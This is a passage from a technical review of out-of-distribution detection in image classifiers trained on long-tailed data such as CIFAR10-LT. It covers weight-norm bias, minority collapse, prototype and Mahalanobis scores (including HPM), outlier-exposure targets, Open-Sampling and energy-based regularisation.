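where $h(x)$ is the feature vector, $w_y$ is the weight vector of class $y$ and $b_y$ is a single number, the bias term. The bias is the obvious place for the log prior, since it adds the same amount to a class's logit for every image. A difference of 4.6 between the biases of airplane and truck would reproduce the Bayesian argument exactly.

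In practice the weight vectors seem to matter more than the bias terms. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, dropped the bias terms from one of their methods because they had a negligible effect on the logits and predictions. They also found that after ordinary training, the norm of a class's weight vector, $\lVert w_y \rVert$, correlates with the number of training images in the class. When they retrained the final layer on batches that drew equally from all classes, the norms became more similar. The classes and features stayed the same, so this ties the difference in norms to how often the network saw each class.

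*Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective* (2021) plots the norms for CIFAR-10-LT and describes those of majority classes as generally larger. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) still gives this as the established reason for a classifier's bias towards head classes, but adds no new measurements to support it.

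Cross-entropy's weight updates are a plausible mechanism. Each training image pulls the weight vector of its own class towards its features and pushes the vectors of all other classes away. Both effects are stronger when the error is larger. In one pass through CIFAR10-LT, the airplane vector gets 5,000 pulls and 7,406 pushes, while the truck vector gets 50 pulls and 12,356 pushes. The truck vector therefore has far fewer chances to grow in the direction of truck features.

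Unlike a prior, a larger weight norm favours a head class only for outliers whose features point partly in the direction of that class's weight vector, and the effect is small when the feature vector is short. This is because the product $w_y \cdot h(x)$ equals $\lVert w_y \rVert \lVert h(x) \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Suppose the weight vectors of airplane and truck have norms of 1.2 and 0.8, and an outlier's feature vector has length 10 and a cosine of 0.5 with both. The logits are 6 and 4, so airplane gets 7.4 times the probability of truck. If the feature vector has length 1 instead, the logits are 0.6 and 0.4, and the ratio falls to 1.2. If the length is 10 but the cosine is −0.5, the logits are −6 and −4, and truck gets the higher probability.

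Feature length may reconcile the negligible effect of the biases with the finding by Kang, Setlur and colleagues that biases dominate far from the training data. On familiar images, the feature vectors are long, and their product with the weights outweighs the bias. On very unfamiliar inputs, the features shrink, leaving mostly the biases, including those of earlier layers. This explanation is tentative because the two findings come from different networks. If it is right, class frequency affects far outliers mainly through the biases and near outliers mainly through the weights.

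Kang, Xie and colleagues correct the norms directly with τ-normalisation, which replaces $w_y$ by $w_y / \lVert w_y \rVert^\tau$. All norms become equal at $\tau = 1$ and nothing changes at $\tau = 0$; they choose a value in between. In the example, $\tau = 1$ would give both classes a logit of 5 and remove airplane's lead. Wang and colleagues combined this weight normalisation with outlier exposure, and AUROC barely changed. Equal norms can improve the choice between two classes without making outliers easier to detect.

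### Minority collapse

Strong imbalance changes the directions of the weight vectors as well as their norms. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, using a simplified network model that keeps only the final layer. The model treats the feature vector of each training image as a free variable and minimises the cross-entropy, with limits on the average squared length of the features and of the weights. When classes are equal in size, the best weight vectors have equal norms and point as far apart as possible. For ten classes, the cosine between any two is −1/9.

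Fang and colleagues then divided the classes into a majority group and a minority group, with equal class sizes within each group. They found that as the imbalance ratio rises, the weight vectors of the minority classes move closer together, and beyond some finite ratio the vectors merge into one. They call this minority collapse. It happens because the majority classes dominate the loss, so the best solution uses the limited weight and feature lengths to separate those classes from each other. They proved the collapse only in the limit as the ratio goes to infinity; the merging at a finite ratio is a numerical result.

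They also found the effect in real networks when they trained two standard architectures on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), with three, five or seven of the ten classes as the majority. In each case the angles between the minority vectors fell to zero once the ratio was large enough, and their norms became nearly identical.

Without bias terms, which the model omits, classes with the same weight vector get the same logit for every image. If seven classes merge, none of them can have a probability above 1/7, or 14.3%. A genuine image from one of these classes then either has a very low MSP or has a majority class as its top class. The same limit applies to outliers, so any outlier with an MSP above 14.3% is assigned to a majority class. Complete collapse would make both errors unavoidable for an MSP detector. It would also invalidate the first step of the Bayesian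 argument, because the network would no longer estimate separate probabilities for the minority classes.

Networks trained on CIFAR10-LT do not seem to reach that point. If all the tail classes had merged, their average accuracy would be at most 50% with two tail classes and lower with more, yet Miao and colleagues measured 55.91% with outlier exposure. In a related experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the minority classes at about five images each and enlarged only the majority classes. At a ratio of 1,000, ten times that of CIFAR10-LT, test performance on the minority classes deteriorated, and they describe collapse at that ratio as complete or about to occur. CIFAR10-LT also has ten different class sizes, which a model with two sizes does not cover.

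Partial collapse is more likely. Even below the critical ratio, the minority-class vectors are closer together than the majority-class ones, so the network's probabilities for different minority classes can be hard to tell apart. In the simplified model, the critical ratio is lower when there are fewer minority classes or when the limits on vector length are tighter, which corresponds to stronger weight decay in training.

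### Class size and class identity in CIFAR10-LT

Classes in CIFAR10-LT get smaller in alphabetical order, so the three largest are always airplane, automobile and bird. Any comparison of head and tail classes therefore also compares airplanes, automobiles and birds with horses, ships and trucks. Photographs of airplanes often show a small object against a plain sky, while many test outliers are scenes or close-ups of surfaces. A network might label many of these outliers as airplanes even if every class were the same size.

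Reversing the class order, so that the set has 5,000 trucks and 50 airplanes, would test this. A classifier trained on that set should assign the outliers to truck, ship and horse if frequency determines the labels, and still to airplane if appearance does. The CIFAR10-LT results from Wang, Miao, Liu and their colleagues don't separate the two effects because they come from the standard set.

Other experiments support a real effect of frequency. Jiang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment ten times with randomly chosen tail classes and report that one of their prior-based detectors performed consistently. They also compared an imbalanced training set with a balanced one with the same total number of images, a control that the comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR10-LT lacks. All four detectors they tested, including MSP and energy, did worse after training on the imbalanced set. But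 these experiments measure overall detection performance, not which labels the outliers get.

There is similar evidence for the weights. Fang and colleagues varied the number of majority classes from three to seven, so at least four classes on each dataset must have been in the minority in one experiment and in the majority in another. The collapse occurred in the minority group each time.

The best evidence that class frequency affects the labels outliers receive is that Liu and colleagues also found accepted outliers concentrated in head classes on CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT. With 100 or 1,000 classes, the frequent ones are less likely to all resemble the outliers by chance, so frequency is probably a cause of the head-class labels. However, these results do not show how much of the preference for airplane in CIFAR10-LT is due to the class's 5,000 images rather than to what airplanes look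 like.

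## How class frequency shapes features and the nearest class prototype

A detector based on class prototypes does not use the output layer, where weight norms and bias terms favour head classes. It computes the feature vector $h(x)$, assigns the input to the class with the nearest prototype,

$$\hat c(x) = \arg\min_c \lVert h(x) - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

and takes the negative distance as the familiarity score. No class prior appears in either step. Class frequency still affects the result, because the network learned its features through the output layer. For a training image of class $y$, cross-entropy pushes the feature vector in the direction $w_y - \sum_c p_c(x)\, w_c$, which is towards the weight vector of its own class and away from an average of all the weight vectors. The lengths and directions of those vectors depend on class size, so the features do too, and removing the output layer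 after training does not change them.

Prototypes can also favour some classes directly. Expanding the square and dropping $\lVert h(x) \rVert^2$, which is the same for every class, shows that the nearest prototype belongs to the class with the largest

$$\mu_c \cdot h(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$$

This is a linear classifier whose weight vectors are the prototypes. A longer prototype gives its class a larger weight vector but a lower bias.

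Ziwei Liu, Zhongqi Miao and colleagues proposed Open Long-Tail Recognition, the early prototype method mentioned above, in the 2019 paper that also introduced ImageNet-LT. Some later methods learn the tail prototypes during training.

### Prototype length

An invented example shows how length can decide the assignment. The head prototype has length 10, the tail prototype has length 13, and they are at right angles. An outlier's feature vector has length 4 and points exactly between them, at 45 degrees to each. The squared distances are

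$$10^2 + 4^2 - 2 \cdot 10 \cdot 4 \cos 45^\circ \approx 59 \qquad 13^2 + 4^2 - 2 \cdot 13 \cdot 4 \cos 45^\circ \approx 111$$

The nearest-prototype rule assigns the outlier to the head class even though the outlier's vector makes the same angle with both class prototypes. Scaling all three vectors to length 1 makes the outlier's squared distance to each prototype 0.59, so the classes tie.

More generally, let the head prototype have length $a$, the tail prototype a greater length $b$, and the outlier length $r$ and the same angle $\theta$ to both. The squared distance to the tail prototype exceeds that to the head prototype by $(b-a)(a+b-2r\cos\theta)$, so the outlier is closer to the head prototype when $a + b > 2r\cos\theta$. In the example, $a + b$ is 23 and $2r\cos\theta$ is 5.7. An outlier of length 20 in the same direction is closer to the tail prototype, with squared distances of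 217 to the head and 201 to the tail.

Short feature vectors are probably common among far outliers, if Kang, Setlur and colleagues are right that the features of unfamiliar inputs shrink in the later layers. A vector close to the origin is nearest to the shortest prototype, whatever its direction. With no class prior in the score, these outliers therefore get head-class labels if head prototypes are the shortest, and tail-class labels if tail prototypes are. In the example, they are also about 10 away from the nearest prototype, so many thresholds would reject them.

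### Which classes have longer features

Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, measured feature lengths in several networks trained on CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT. Tail features were about 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as head features. The 13-to-10 ratio in the example is in this range.

The weight norms may explain this, because a class with a short weight vector needs longer features to reach the same logit at the same angle. In the earlier example, where the weight norms are 1.2 for airplane and 0.8 for truck, truck features have to be 1.5 times as long as airplane features.

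Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, derived the same pattern in a simplified model that treats the features as free variables. A rough version for a single class shows how it works. Suppose its $n$ training images all have feature length $a$, its weight vector has length $b$, and the product $ab$ must reach some value $m$. A penalty on squared lengths then costs $b^2 + na^2$, because the class has one weight vector but $n$ feature vectors. The cheapest solution is

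$$a^2 = \frac{m}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad b^2 = m\sqrt{n}$$

Long features add a large total penalty when a class has many images, so head classes get long weight vectors and short features, while tail classes get short weight vectors and long features. The full solution also accounts for interactions between classes. With ten classes, five of them 100 times as large as the others, the small classes' features are 2.9 times as long as the large classes' features, and the large classes' weight vectors are 2.4 times as long as the small classes' weight vectors. In experiments, the weights of trained networks approached their predicted values faster than the features did, and the fit worsened as imbalance grew.

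The effect of class frequency on feature length seems to depend on weight decay, the penalty on large weights that most training includes. In *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem*, Hasegawa and Sato (2023) trained networks with and without weight decay on long-tailed datasets including CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT. The length of a class's mean training feature had almost no relation to class size without weight decay, but with it, the means of the largest classes were a fifth to half as long as those of the smallest.

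Hasegawa and Sato also found that this pattern does not occur in test features, which points to another cause of tail rejection. Detectors compute their prototypes from training images. If the truck prototype has length 13 and a new truck's feature vector has length 10 in the same direction, the squared distance between them is 9. An airplane whose feature vector matches its prototype in both length and direction has a distance of zero, so the truck looks less familiar even though it also matches its prototype's direction.

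Theory also allows the reverse order of lengths. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, solved a model in which features can't be negative, as is the case after the common ReLU activation. The squared feature length of class $k$ is proportional to $M_k / \sqrt{n_k}$, where $n_k$ is its number of images and $M_k$ is the margin between its correct logit and the others. Rearranging their formula for the margin gives

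$$M_k = \log\!\left(1 + K\left(\sqrt{n_k / n^*} - 1\right)\right)$$

for classes larger than a threshold size $n^*$, which rises with the strength of regularisation. At or below the threshold, the margin and the feature length are both zero. As a class gets smaller, dividing by $\sqrt{n_k}$ lengthens its features while the falling margin shortens them, and close to the threshold the margin has the larger effect.

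With ten classes, features are longest in a class about three times the threshold size. If the threshold for CIFAR10-LT were 48 images, horse features would be 1.7 times as long as airplane features, but truck features would be only 0.64 times as long. A threshold that high would require unusually strong regularisation. At the strengths that Dang and colleagues used for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the formula gives a threshold of about two images for CIFAR10-LT and truck features about 2.5 times as long as airplane features. These figures are only a rough guide, because their model penalises feature length directly and ordinary training does not.

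Other work treats short tail features as the problem. Li, Cheung and Jiang (2023), in *Feature-Balanced Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, subtract an extra term from the logit of each class $j$ during training:

$$\alpha\, \frac{\log n_{\max} - \log n_j}{\lVert h(x) \rVert}$$

The term is zero for the largest class and greatest for the smallest. It shrinks as the feature vector gets longer, so the network can reduce its loss on tail images by lengthening their features. On CIFAR10-LT, overall accuracy rose from 71.07% to 82.46%, and truck accuracy from 44.6% to 81.9%. This is compatible with the finding that tail features are longer in training, because the loss is meant to offset small weight norms and the reported gains are on test images. Li and colleagues did not test outliers. Their loss could make tail prototypes still longer relative to head prototypes, and more outliers with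 short feature vectors would then be assigned to head classes.

*MARVEL* claims the opposite about trained networks: that feature norms often correlate with class frequency and lead classifiers to favour head classes. It cites earlier work for this and reports no measurement. The correlation is well documented for weight vectors, so the claim may be about those instead. In the available measurements, training features more often have larger norms in tail classes than in head classes, though the size of the difference varies with the training procedure.

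Class size may also change the directions of prototypes. In *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, Hong and Ling (2023) proved that, in a model that allows negative features, the angles between class means depend on class size and the means of minority classes can merge into one vector. Rescaling could not separate merged prototypes, because every input would be equally far from all of them. In Dang and colleagues' model, by contrast, any two non-zero class means are at right angles regardless of class size.

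### Mahalanobis distance with few images

Plain distance treats all directions alike, but a class may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for this. In its squared form, which detectors use as the score, the distance from an input to class $c$ is

$$d_c(x) = (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

where $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance matrix of the class's training features. The familiarity score is $-\min_c d_c(x)$. Along a principal direction of the class, the formula divides the squared displacement by the variance. A displacement of 1 therefore costs 4 where the variance is 0.25, and 0.25 where the variance is 4.

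Estimating the variances takes many images. A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ images has rank at most $n-1$, so it describes variation in at most $n-1$ independent directions. A ResNet18 produces 512 features, but 50 truck images can show variation in at most 49 directions. The five smallest classes of CIFAR10-LT, from dog to truck, all have too few images for a full-rank estimate. So does every class in CIFAR100-LT, where the largest has only 500.

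The estimated variance is zero in the uncovered directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant $\lambda$, called a ridge term, to the variance in every direction. The distance can then be computed, but in the uncovered directions it depends on $\lambda$ and not on the class.

In a second invented example, the ridge term is 0.01, and in some direction the head class has a variance of 0.09 while the tail images show no variation. A displacement of 1 in that direction gives a distance of $1/0.01 = 100$ from the tail class and $1/(0.09+0.01) = 10$ from the head class. The detector therefore assigns an outlier displaced equally from both prototypes to the head class. A real truck that differs from the training trucks in this direction also gets a distance of 100 from its own class, so the detector may reject it or find it closer to another class.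 With a ridge term of 0.1, the distances would be 10 and 5.3, although neither class has changed.

Genuine trucks could easily have this problem. If a new truck differed equally in all 512 dimensions, about 90% of its squared distance from the prototype would lie outside the 49 dimensions that the training trucks span. Real features vary more in some directions than others, so the true share could be quite different.

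The covariance estimates appear even poorer than the rank limit implies. Peng and colleagues calculated the effective rank (roughly the number of directions with substantial variance) of separate class covariances in four networks trained on CIFAR100-LT, and found a median of about 3.3. Roy and colleagues had suspected a similar problem in their skin-disease data.

### Hyperspherical Pooled Mahalanobis

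Peng and colleagues correct for both feature length and covariance rank with a score called Hyperspherical Pooled Mahalanobis (HPM). It needs no retraining and no auxiliary outliers:

1. Run the training images through the trained network and divide each feature vector by its length, giving $z = h / \lVert h \rVert$.
2. Average the unit-length vectors of each class to get its prototype $\mu_c^z$.
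3. Subtract the class prototype from each training vector and estimate a single covariance matrix from all the differences together.
4. Scale the feature vector of a test input to unit length, compute its Mahalanobis distance to every prototype with the shared matrix, and keep the smallest. A large value indicates an outlier.

The shared matrix, for $N$ training images in $K$ classes, is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N-K} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} (z_i - \mu_c^z)(z_i - \mu_c^z)^\top + \lambda I$$

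where $I$ is the identity matrix. CIFAR10-LT has 12,406 images, easily enough to estimate 512 dimensions. If the shared variance in the second example is 0.08, a displacement of 1 costs about 11 for both classes. In the four CIFAR100-LT networks, the median effective rank rose to about 115.5 with unit-length features and a shared covariance.

The simplest network in the experiments is trained with logit-adjusted cross-entropy. The table gives its AUROC for each combination of the two changes.

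| Feature length | Covariance | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One per class | 46.49 | 50.40 |
| Original | Shared | 45.39 | 54.81 |
| Scaled to 1 | One per class | 77.65 | 71.95 |
| Scaled to 1 (HPM) | Shared | 85.67 | 78.35 |

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance performs no better than chance on either dataset. Most of the improvement comes from scaling the features to unit length, which adds 31 points on CIFAR10-LT and 22 on CIFAR100-LT. A shared covariance adds another 8 and 6 points after this scaling, but does little without it.

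It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from removing the effect of class frequency. Scaling removes every difference in length, including those between images of the same class and between familiar images and outliers. A gain of 31 points also seems large for a tail-to-head length ratio of at most about 1.5. Running the same four detectors on a network trained on balanced data would help separate these causes, but the experiments cover only long-tailed training sets. AUROC does not measure which class each outlier was nearest to, so the results are not direct evidence that HPM reduces head-class bias.

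Class frequency still enters HPM in three ways:

- **The shared covariance gives each image equal weight.** Airplanes supply about 40% of the differences in CIFAR10-LT and trucks 0.4%, so the matrix mainly describes how the large classes vary. A truck that varies in its own way can still score as unfamiliar.
- **Tail prototypes are less certain.** The expected squared error of a class mean is the class's total variance divided by its number of images. With equal variance, the error for trucks is 100 times that for airplanes.
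- **The prototypes can still differ in length.** Step 2 averages unit vectors without rescaling the result, so a class whose images point in more varied directions gets a shorter prototype.

An example with Euclidean distance shows the last effect. If two prototypes have lengths 0.95 and 0.85, and a unit-length outlier is at 45 degrees to both, the squared distances are 0.56 and 0.52. The outlier is therefore assigned to the class with the shorter prototype, which is the one with more varied training images. This class could be head or tail, depending on how tightly the network clusters the few tail images.

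The plain network gained much less from HPM when the training set was ImageNet-100-LT and the outliers were other ImageNet classes. Its AUROC rose only from 52.85 to 63.47, whereas the seven networks with specialised training gained between 23 and 45 points. The score therefore still worked on this test, and the plain network's features probably limited its gain. Peng and colleagues do not present HPM as a universal substitute for specialised training.

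### Feature variation that leaves the logits unchanged

Another reason to use features, according to Peng and colleagues, is that energy and MSP depend only on the logits. The output layer computes $Wh(x) + b$, where $W$ has one row per class. If a change $v$ in the feature vector $h(x)$ lies in the null space of $W$, meaning $Wv = 0$, then the logits, energy and MSP all stay the same.

Suppose a network has three features and two classes, with weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and no bias terms. The feature vectors (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 9) both produce logits of 4 and 1, so any detector that uses only the logits, such as energy or MSP, gives them the same score. If the prototype of the first class is (4, 1, 0), the two vectors are at distances 0 and 9 from it, so a distance-based detector can reject the second.

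In the networks used here, which have 512 features, the null space has at least 502 dimensions for ten classes and at least 412 for a hundred. Peng and colleagues measured how much each class's training images vary within this space and found that tail classes often vary more than head classes. This variation could hurt detection as well as help it, because a distance-based detector also responds to unusual but genuine tail images that energy and MSP would treat as ordinary.

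On CIFAR10-LT, the plain network's AUROC is 81.32 with MSP, 85.06 with energy and 85.67 with HPM, so HPM beats energy by only 0.6 points. On CIFAR100-LT, the figures are 67.96, 73.44 and 78.35, and HPM's lead over energy is almost 5 points. The null space is larger with ten classes, but HPM's lead is smaller, so the size of the null space alone does not predict how much a feature-based score will gain. The scores also differ in other ways, including HPM's use of class means and a covariance matrix, so the comparison does not isolate the null space's contribution.

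## What a classifier should be taught to output on outliers

Scores such as HPM leave the trained network as it is. Many other corrections change what the network learns, starting with its output on auxiliary outliers. Outlier exposure trains that output towards the uniform distribution, but its outlier term works with any target distribution $t$ over the $K$ classes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{auxiliary}}\Big[-\sum_{c=1}^{K} t_c \log p_c(x')\Big]$$

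Outlier exposure sets every $t_c$ to $1/K$. When the classes are unequal, the class prior, $t_c = \pi_c$, is the obvious alternative.

### Uniform output or class prior

The class prior and the uniform distribution both describe the output of a network that has no evidence about the class, but they assume different base rates. If 40.3% of all images are airplanes, as in the CIFAR10-LT training set, someone who has not seen the image should assign airplane a probability of 40.3%. If all ten classes are equally common, as in the test set, that probability should be 10%. Logit adjustment turns an output equal to the class prior into a uniform one.

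Wei, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Sampling*, give a theoretical argument for the uniform target. Suppose the training data consist of $N$ familiar images and $M$ outliers with random labels drawn from $t$. Among training images that look like $x$, label $y$ then occurs in proportion to

$$N\,\pi_y\,P(x \mid y) + M\,t_y\,P_{\text{out}}(x)$$

With uniform labels, the second term is the same for every class, so it doesn't change the best prediction for $x$. With labels drawn from the class prior, the sum becomes $\pi_y\,[N P(x \mid y) + M P_{\text{out}}(x)]$, and the outliers shift the prediction towards frequent classes. Dividing by $\pi_y$, as logit adjustment does, cancels this shift. By this reasoning, the uniform target is neutral for a classifier used without logit adjustment, and the class prior is neutral for one used with it.

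The argument applies only where outliers resemble familiar images. If none did, $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ would be zero for every familiar image, and any labels for the outliers would be harmless. But when Wei and colleagues gave every auxiliary outlier the label of one minority class, test accuracy on CIFAR10-LT fell.

Jiang and colleagues favour the class prior as the target because of their theorem that an outlier's output should equal it. Miao and colleagues also blame the uniform target for the weak results of outlier exposure on long-tailed data, but they object to a prior estimated from class sizes too, because it can increase the network's bias towards head classes.

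Whether this objection applies depends on the probability the classifier currently gives the outlier for the frequent class. Training changes the logit of class $c$ in proportion to $t_c - p_c(x')$. If an outlier currently gets 95% for airplane, this difference is -0.85 for the uniform target and -0.55 for the class prior, so both lower the airplane logit. If it gets 30%, the difference is -0.20 for the uniform target but +0.10 for the class prior, so the class prior raises the logit. A prior-shaped target therefore still reduces confident mistakes, but it makes airplane the top class for outliers that had no clear label before. Whether a detector then accepts more of these outliers depends on the score it uses.

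### Matching the score to the target

If training towards the class prior works perfectly, the classifier outputs the prior on an outlier. The outlier's MSP is then the largest class prior, 0.403, so an MSP detector ranks it as more in-distribution than a genuine truck recognised with a probability of 0.35. The table compares MSP with two scores that use the prior. Jiang and colleagues' modified MSP is the largest excess of any class's probability over its prior, and the other score is the divergence from the prior, $\sum_c p_c \log(p_c/\pi_c)$. For the truck and airplane images, the remaining probability is spread over the other classes in proportion to their priors.

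| Input | Network's output | MSP | Largest excess over prior | Divergence from prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Equal to the class prior | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 0.35 for truck | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.29 |
| Airplane | 0.95 for airplane | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Outlier | Uniform | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

Both prior-based scores give the first outlier zero and place it below the truck. Divergence fails on the uniform outlier, which scores higher than an airplane recognised at 95%. The uniform output gives truck 10%, about 25 times its prior, and this large ratio raises the divergence. Even an airplane recognised with complete certainty would score only 0.91, the same as the uniform outlier. Divergence should therefore not be used with a network trained with uniform exposure, nor MSP with one trained towards the prior. MSP suits the uniform target because, as Jiang and colleagues show, its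 lowest possible value occurs exactly when the output is uniform.

Divergence also gives higher scores to outliers assigned to tail classes. An outlier that gets 0.35 for truck scores 1.29, the same as the genuine truck, and would pass any threshold that accepts airplanes. Correcting for the prior can thus replace outliers accepted as airplanes with outliers accepted as trucks.

### Detection scores that use the class prior

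Jiang and colleagues apply the prior at test time, to networks trained in the ordinary way and without auxiliary outliers. They have two strategies. Where a score compares the output with the uniform distribution, they replace that distribution with the class prior. Their main example is GradNorm, which measures how strongly the divergence between the uniform distribution and the output would change the network's weights. For the weights of the final layer, this gradient norm works out to

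$$S(x) = \lVert p(x) - u \rVert_1 \, \lVert h(x) \rVert_1$$

where $u$ is the uniform distribution and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The corrected version puts $\pi$ in place of $u$, so an input whose output equals the prior scores zero however long its feature vector is.

For scores without an explicit uniform distribution, Jiang and colleagues multiply the original score by a weight:

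$$W(x) = 1 - \cos\big(p(x), \pi\big)$$

The weight is zero when the output equals the prior and approaches 1 as the two become less similar. They apply this weight to energy and to ODIN, a variant of MSP that divides the logits by a large temperature (here 1,000) before the softmax. The table gives AUROC on their most imbalanced subset of ImageNet, averaged over four outlier sets.

| Score | Correction | Original | Corrected |
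|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | Prior replaces uniform | 71.26 | 76.05 |
| Energy | Weight | 59.93 | 73.02 |
| ODIN | Weight | 60.69 | 77.73 |

These gains are much larger than the 0.7 points for MSP. ODIN's gain is probably larger because a temperature of 1,000 makes the softmax almost flat. A logit 20 above the average raises a class's probability by only about 2%, so the weight, which can range from 0 to 1, largely determines the ranking. Corrected ODIN is then close to a detector that measures only how different the output is from the class prior. Jiang and colleagues tested the cosine term alone and found that it also improved on the baselines but was sensitive to the distribution of the training data.

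Corrected GradNorm's lead over the original scores grew as the training set became more imbalanced, as it should for a correction for class frequency. In separate tests on classes with more than 100 training images, with 20 to 100, and with fewer than 20, most of GradNorm's improvement came from the classes with fewer than 20. The correction therefore seems mainly to reduce tail rejection, although the test does not show which labels the accepted outliers had.

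The weight would be less suitable for CIFAR10-LT. Airplane makes up much of the prior, so an airplane recognised with complete certainty gets a weight of only 0.20, which would cut its score to a fifth. A truck recognised with the same certainty gets 0.99. With 1,000 classes, a single class usually makes up much less of the prior, so the penalty on genuine head-class images is smaller.

Published accounts disagree about whether Jiang and colleagues' method is a training method. Jiang and colleagues write that it changes no network parameters, and Liu and colleagues criticise it for this, because a correction applied after training cannot produce a better-trained detector. Miao and colleagues instead group it with methods that use auxiliary outliers to train the output towards a long-tailed distribution. Setting $t_c = \pi_c$ in the outlier term gives such a training version, and Miao and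 colleagues' "class prior" result probably refers to something like this. If so, that result is evidence about the target and not about the scores in the table.

### Open-Sampling and labels that favour rare classes

Wei and colleagues go in the opposite direction and use auxiliary outliers to make up for the shortage of tail images. Open-Sampling gives each outlier a random label, with class $j$ drawn at the rate

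$$\Gamma_j = \frac{\alpha - \pi_j}{K\alpha - 1}$$

The setting $\alpha$ can't be smaller than the largest class prior. At that minimum, the labels balance the training set with as few outliers as possible. On CIFAR10-LT, it would take 37,594 outliers to bring every class up to 5,000 images. Airplane gets none of them, automobile gets 5.3% and truck gets 13.2%. As $\alpha$ increases, each class's share approaches 10%. At $\alpha = 1$, the shares are already 6.6% for airplane and 11.1% for truck.

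The outlier part of the loss is an ordinary cross-entropy on the random label $\tilde y$, multiplied by a class weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[-K\,\Gamma_{\tilde y}\,\log p_{\tilde y}(x')\big]$$

The method redraws the labels every epoch, so the network cannot memorise them. Averaged over many draws, the loss is smallest when the output is proportional to $\Gamma_j^2$, because $\Gamma_j$ enters once as the sampling rate and once as the weight. At the minimum $\alpha$, the effective target is 0% for airplane, 2.4% for automobile and 14.9% for truck.

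At an imbalance ratio of 100, Open-Sampling raised classification accuracy from 71.61% to 77.62% on CIFAR10-LT and from 37.59% to 40.26% on CIFAR100-LT. When Wei and colleagues added it to Balanced Softmax, a loss that already corrects for class frequency, accuracy on CIFAR10-LT rose only from 78.03% to 79.05%. Much of the gain from the outliers therefore seems to come from correcting for class frequency, which a change in the loss can also do.

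Open-Sampling and a prior-shaped target push outputs in opposite directions. For the same outlier, Open-Sampling would drive the probability of airplane to 0%, while the prior-shaped target would drive it to 40.3%. Either could be right for its own purpose. The prior-shaped target gives the probabilities a network should output when it has no evidence about the class, given the class frequencies in its training data. Open-Sampling uses outliers to counteract the imbalance in those frequencies, mainly to classify familiar images better.

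Open-Sampling's target is also compatible with an MSP detector, which may be why it helps detection at all. The target's largest probability is 0.149, so an outlier that matches it has an MSP close to that of a uniform output and far below the class prior's 0.403. The danger is with tail classes such as truck, because training pushes outliers toward that label and so adds to any slight evidence for it that an outlier still has.

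### Training on energy

Energy-based exposure, which Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed together with the energy score in 2020, avoids the choice between uniform and prior. It adds two penalties to the ordinary cross-entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big]$$

The loss penalizes familiar images whose energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$ and auxiliary outliers whose energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Choi, Jeong and Choi, 2023) sets $m_{\text{in}}$ to −23 and $m_{\text{out}}$ to −5 on CIFAR10-LT, which pushes the energies of familiar images and outliers at least 18 apart.

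The energy penalty on outliers depends on the sum of the exponentiated logits, not on how that sum is divided among the classes. Suppose an outlier has a logit of 4 for all ten classes. Its softmax output is uniform, so the outlier exposure loss is already at its minimum, but its energy is −6.3 and the energy penalty is 1.7. Another outlier has a logit of 4 for airplane and −6 for every other class. The network gives airplane a probability above 99.9%, yet the energy is −4.0 and the penalty is zero. An MSP detector would accept this outlier as an airplane, while an energy detector would reject it because familiar images should have energies near −23.

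Energy exposure can therefore make an outlier easy to detect even if the classifier still confidently assigns it to a head class. It does not remove the tendency towards head-class labels, which Liu and colleagues also found when they counted the errors of an energy-based detector.

### Balanced energy regularisation

Choi and colleagues keep the energy penalty but vary it according to which classes an outlier resembles. They first train a network without outliers, run 300,000 auxiliary images from 80 Million Tiny Images through it, and count how many it assigns to each class. They do this for networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR10-LT. The full CIFAR-10 network serves as a control, which Liu and colleagues' error counts lack.

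| Class | Share of CIFAR10-LT | Outliers given this label, balanced training | Outliers given this label, long-tailed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 40.3% | 11.5% | 25.0% |
| automobile | 24.2% | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| bird | 14.5% | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| cat | 8.7% | 20.4% | 24.9% |
| deer | 5.2% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| dog | 3.1% | 11.9% | 8.5% |
| frog | 1.9% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| horse | 1.1% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
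| ship | 0.7% | 9.9% | 2.4% |
| truck | 0.4% | 16.2% | 3.5% |

Long-tailed training raises the share of outliers labelled as one of the three largest classes from 25% to 49%, and cuts the share labelled as one of the three smallest from 31% to 8%. Class frequency therefore has a large effect on the labels and partly explains the preference for airplane, but appearance matters too. Cat gets as many outliers as airplane with about a fifth of the training images, while automobile, the second-largest class, gets only 8%. The counts include outliers labelled with low confidence, so they don't show how many outliers would be accepted as in-distribution.

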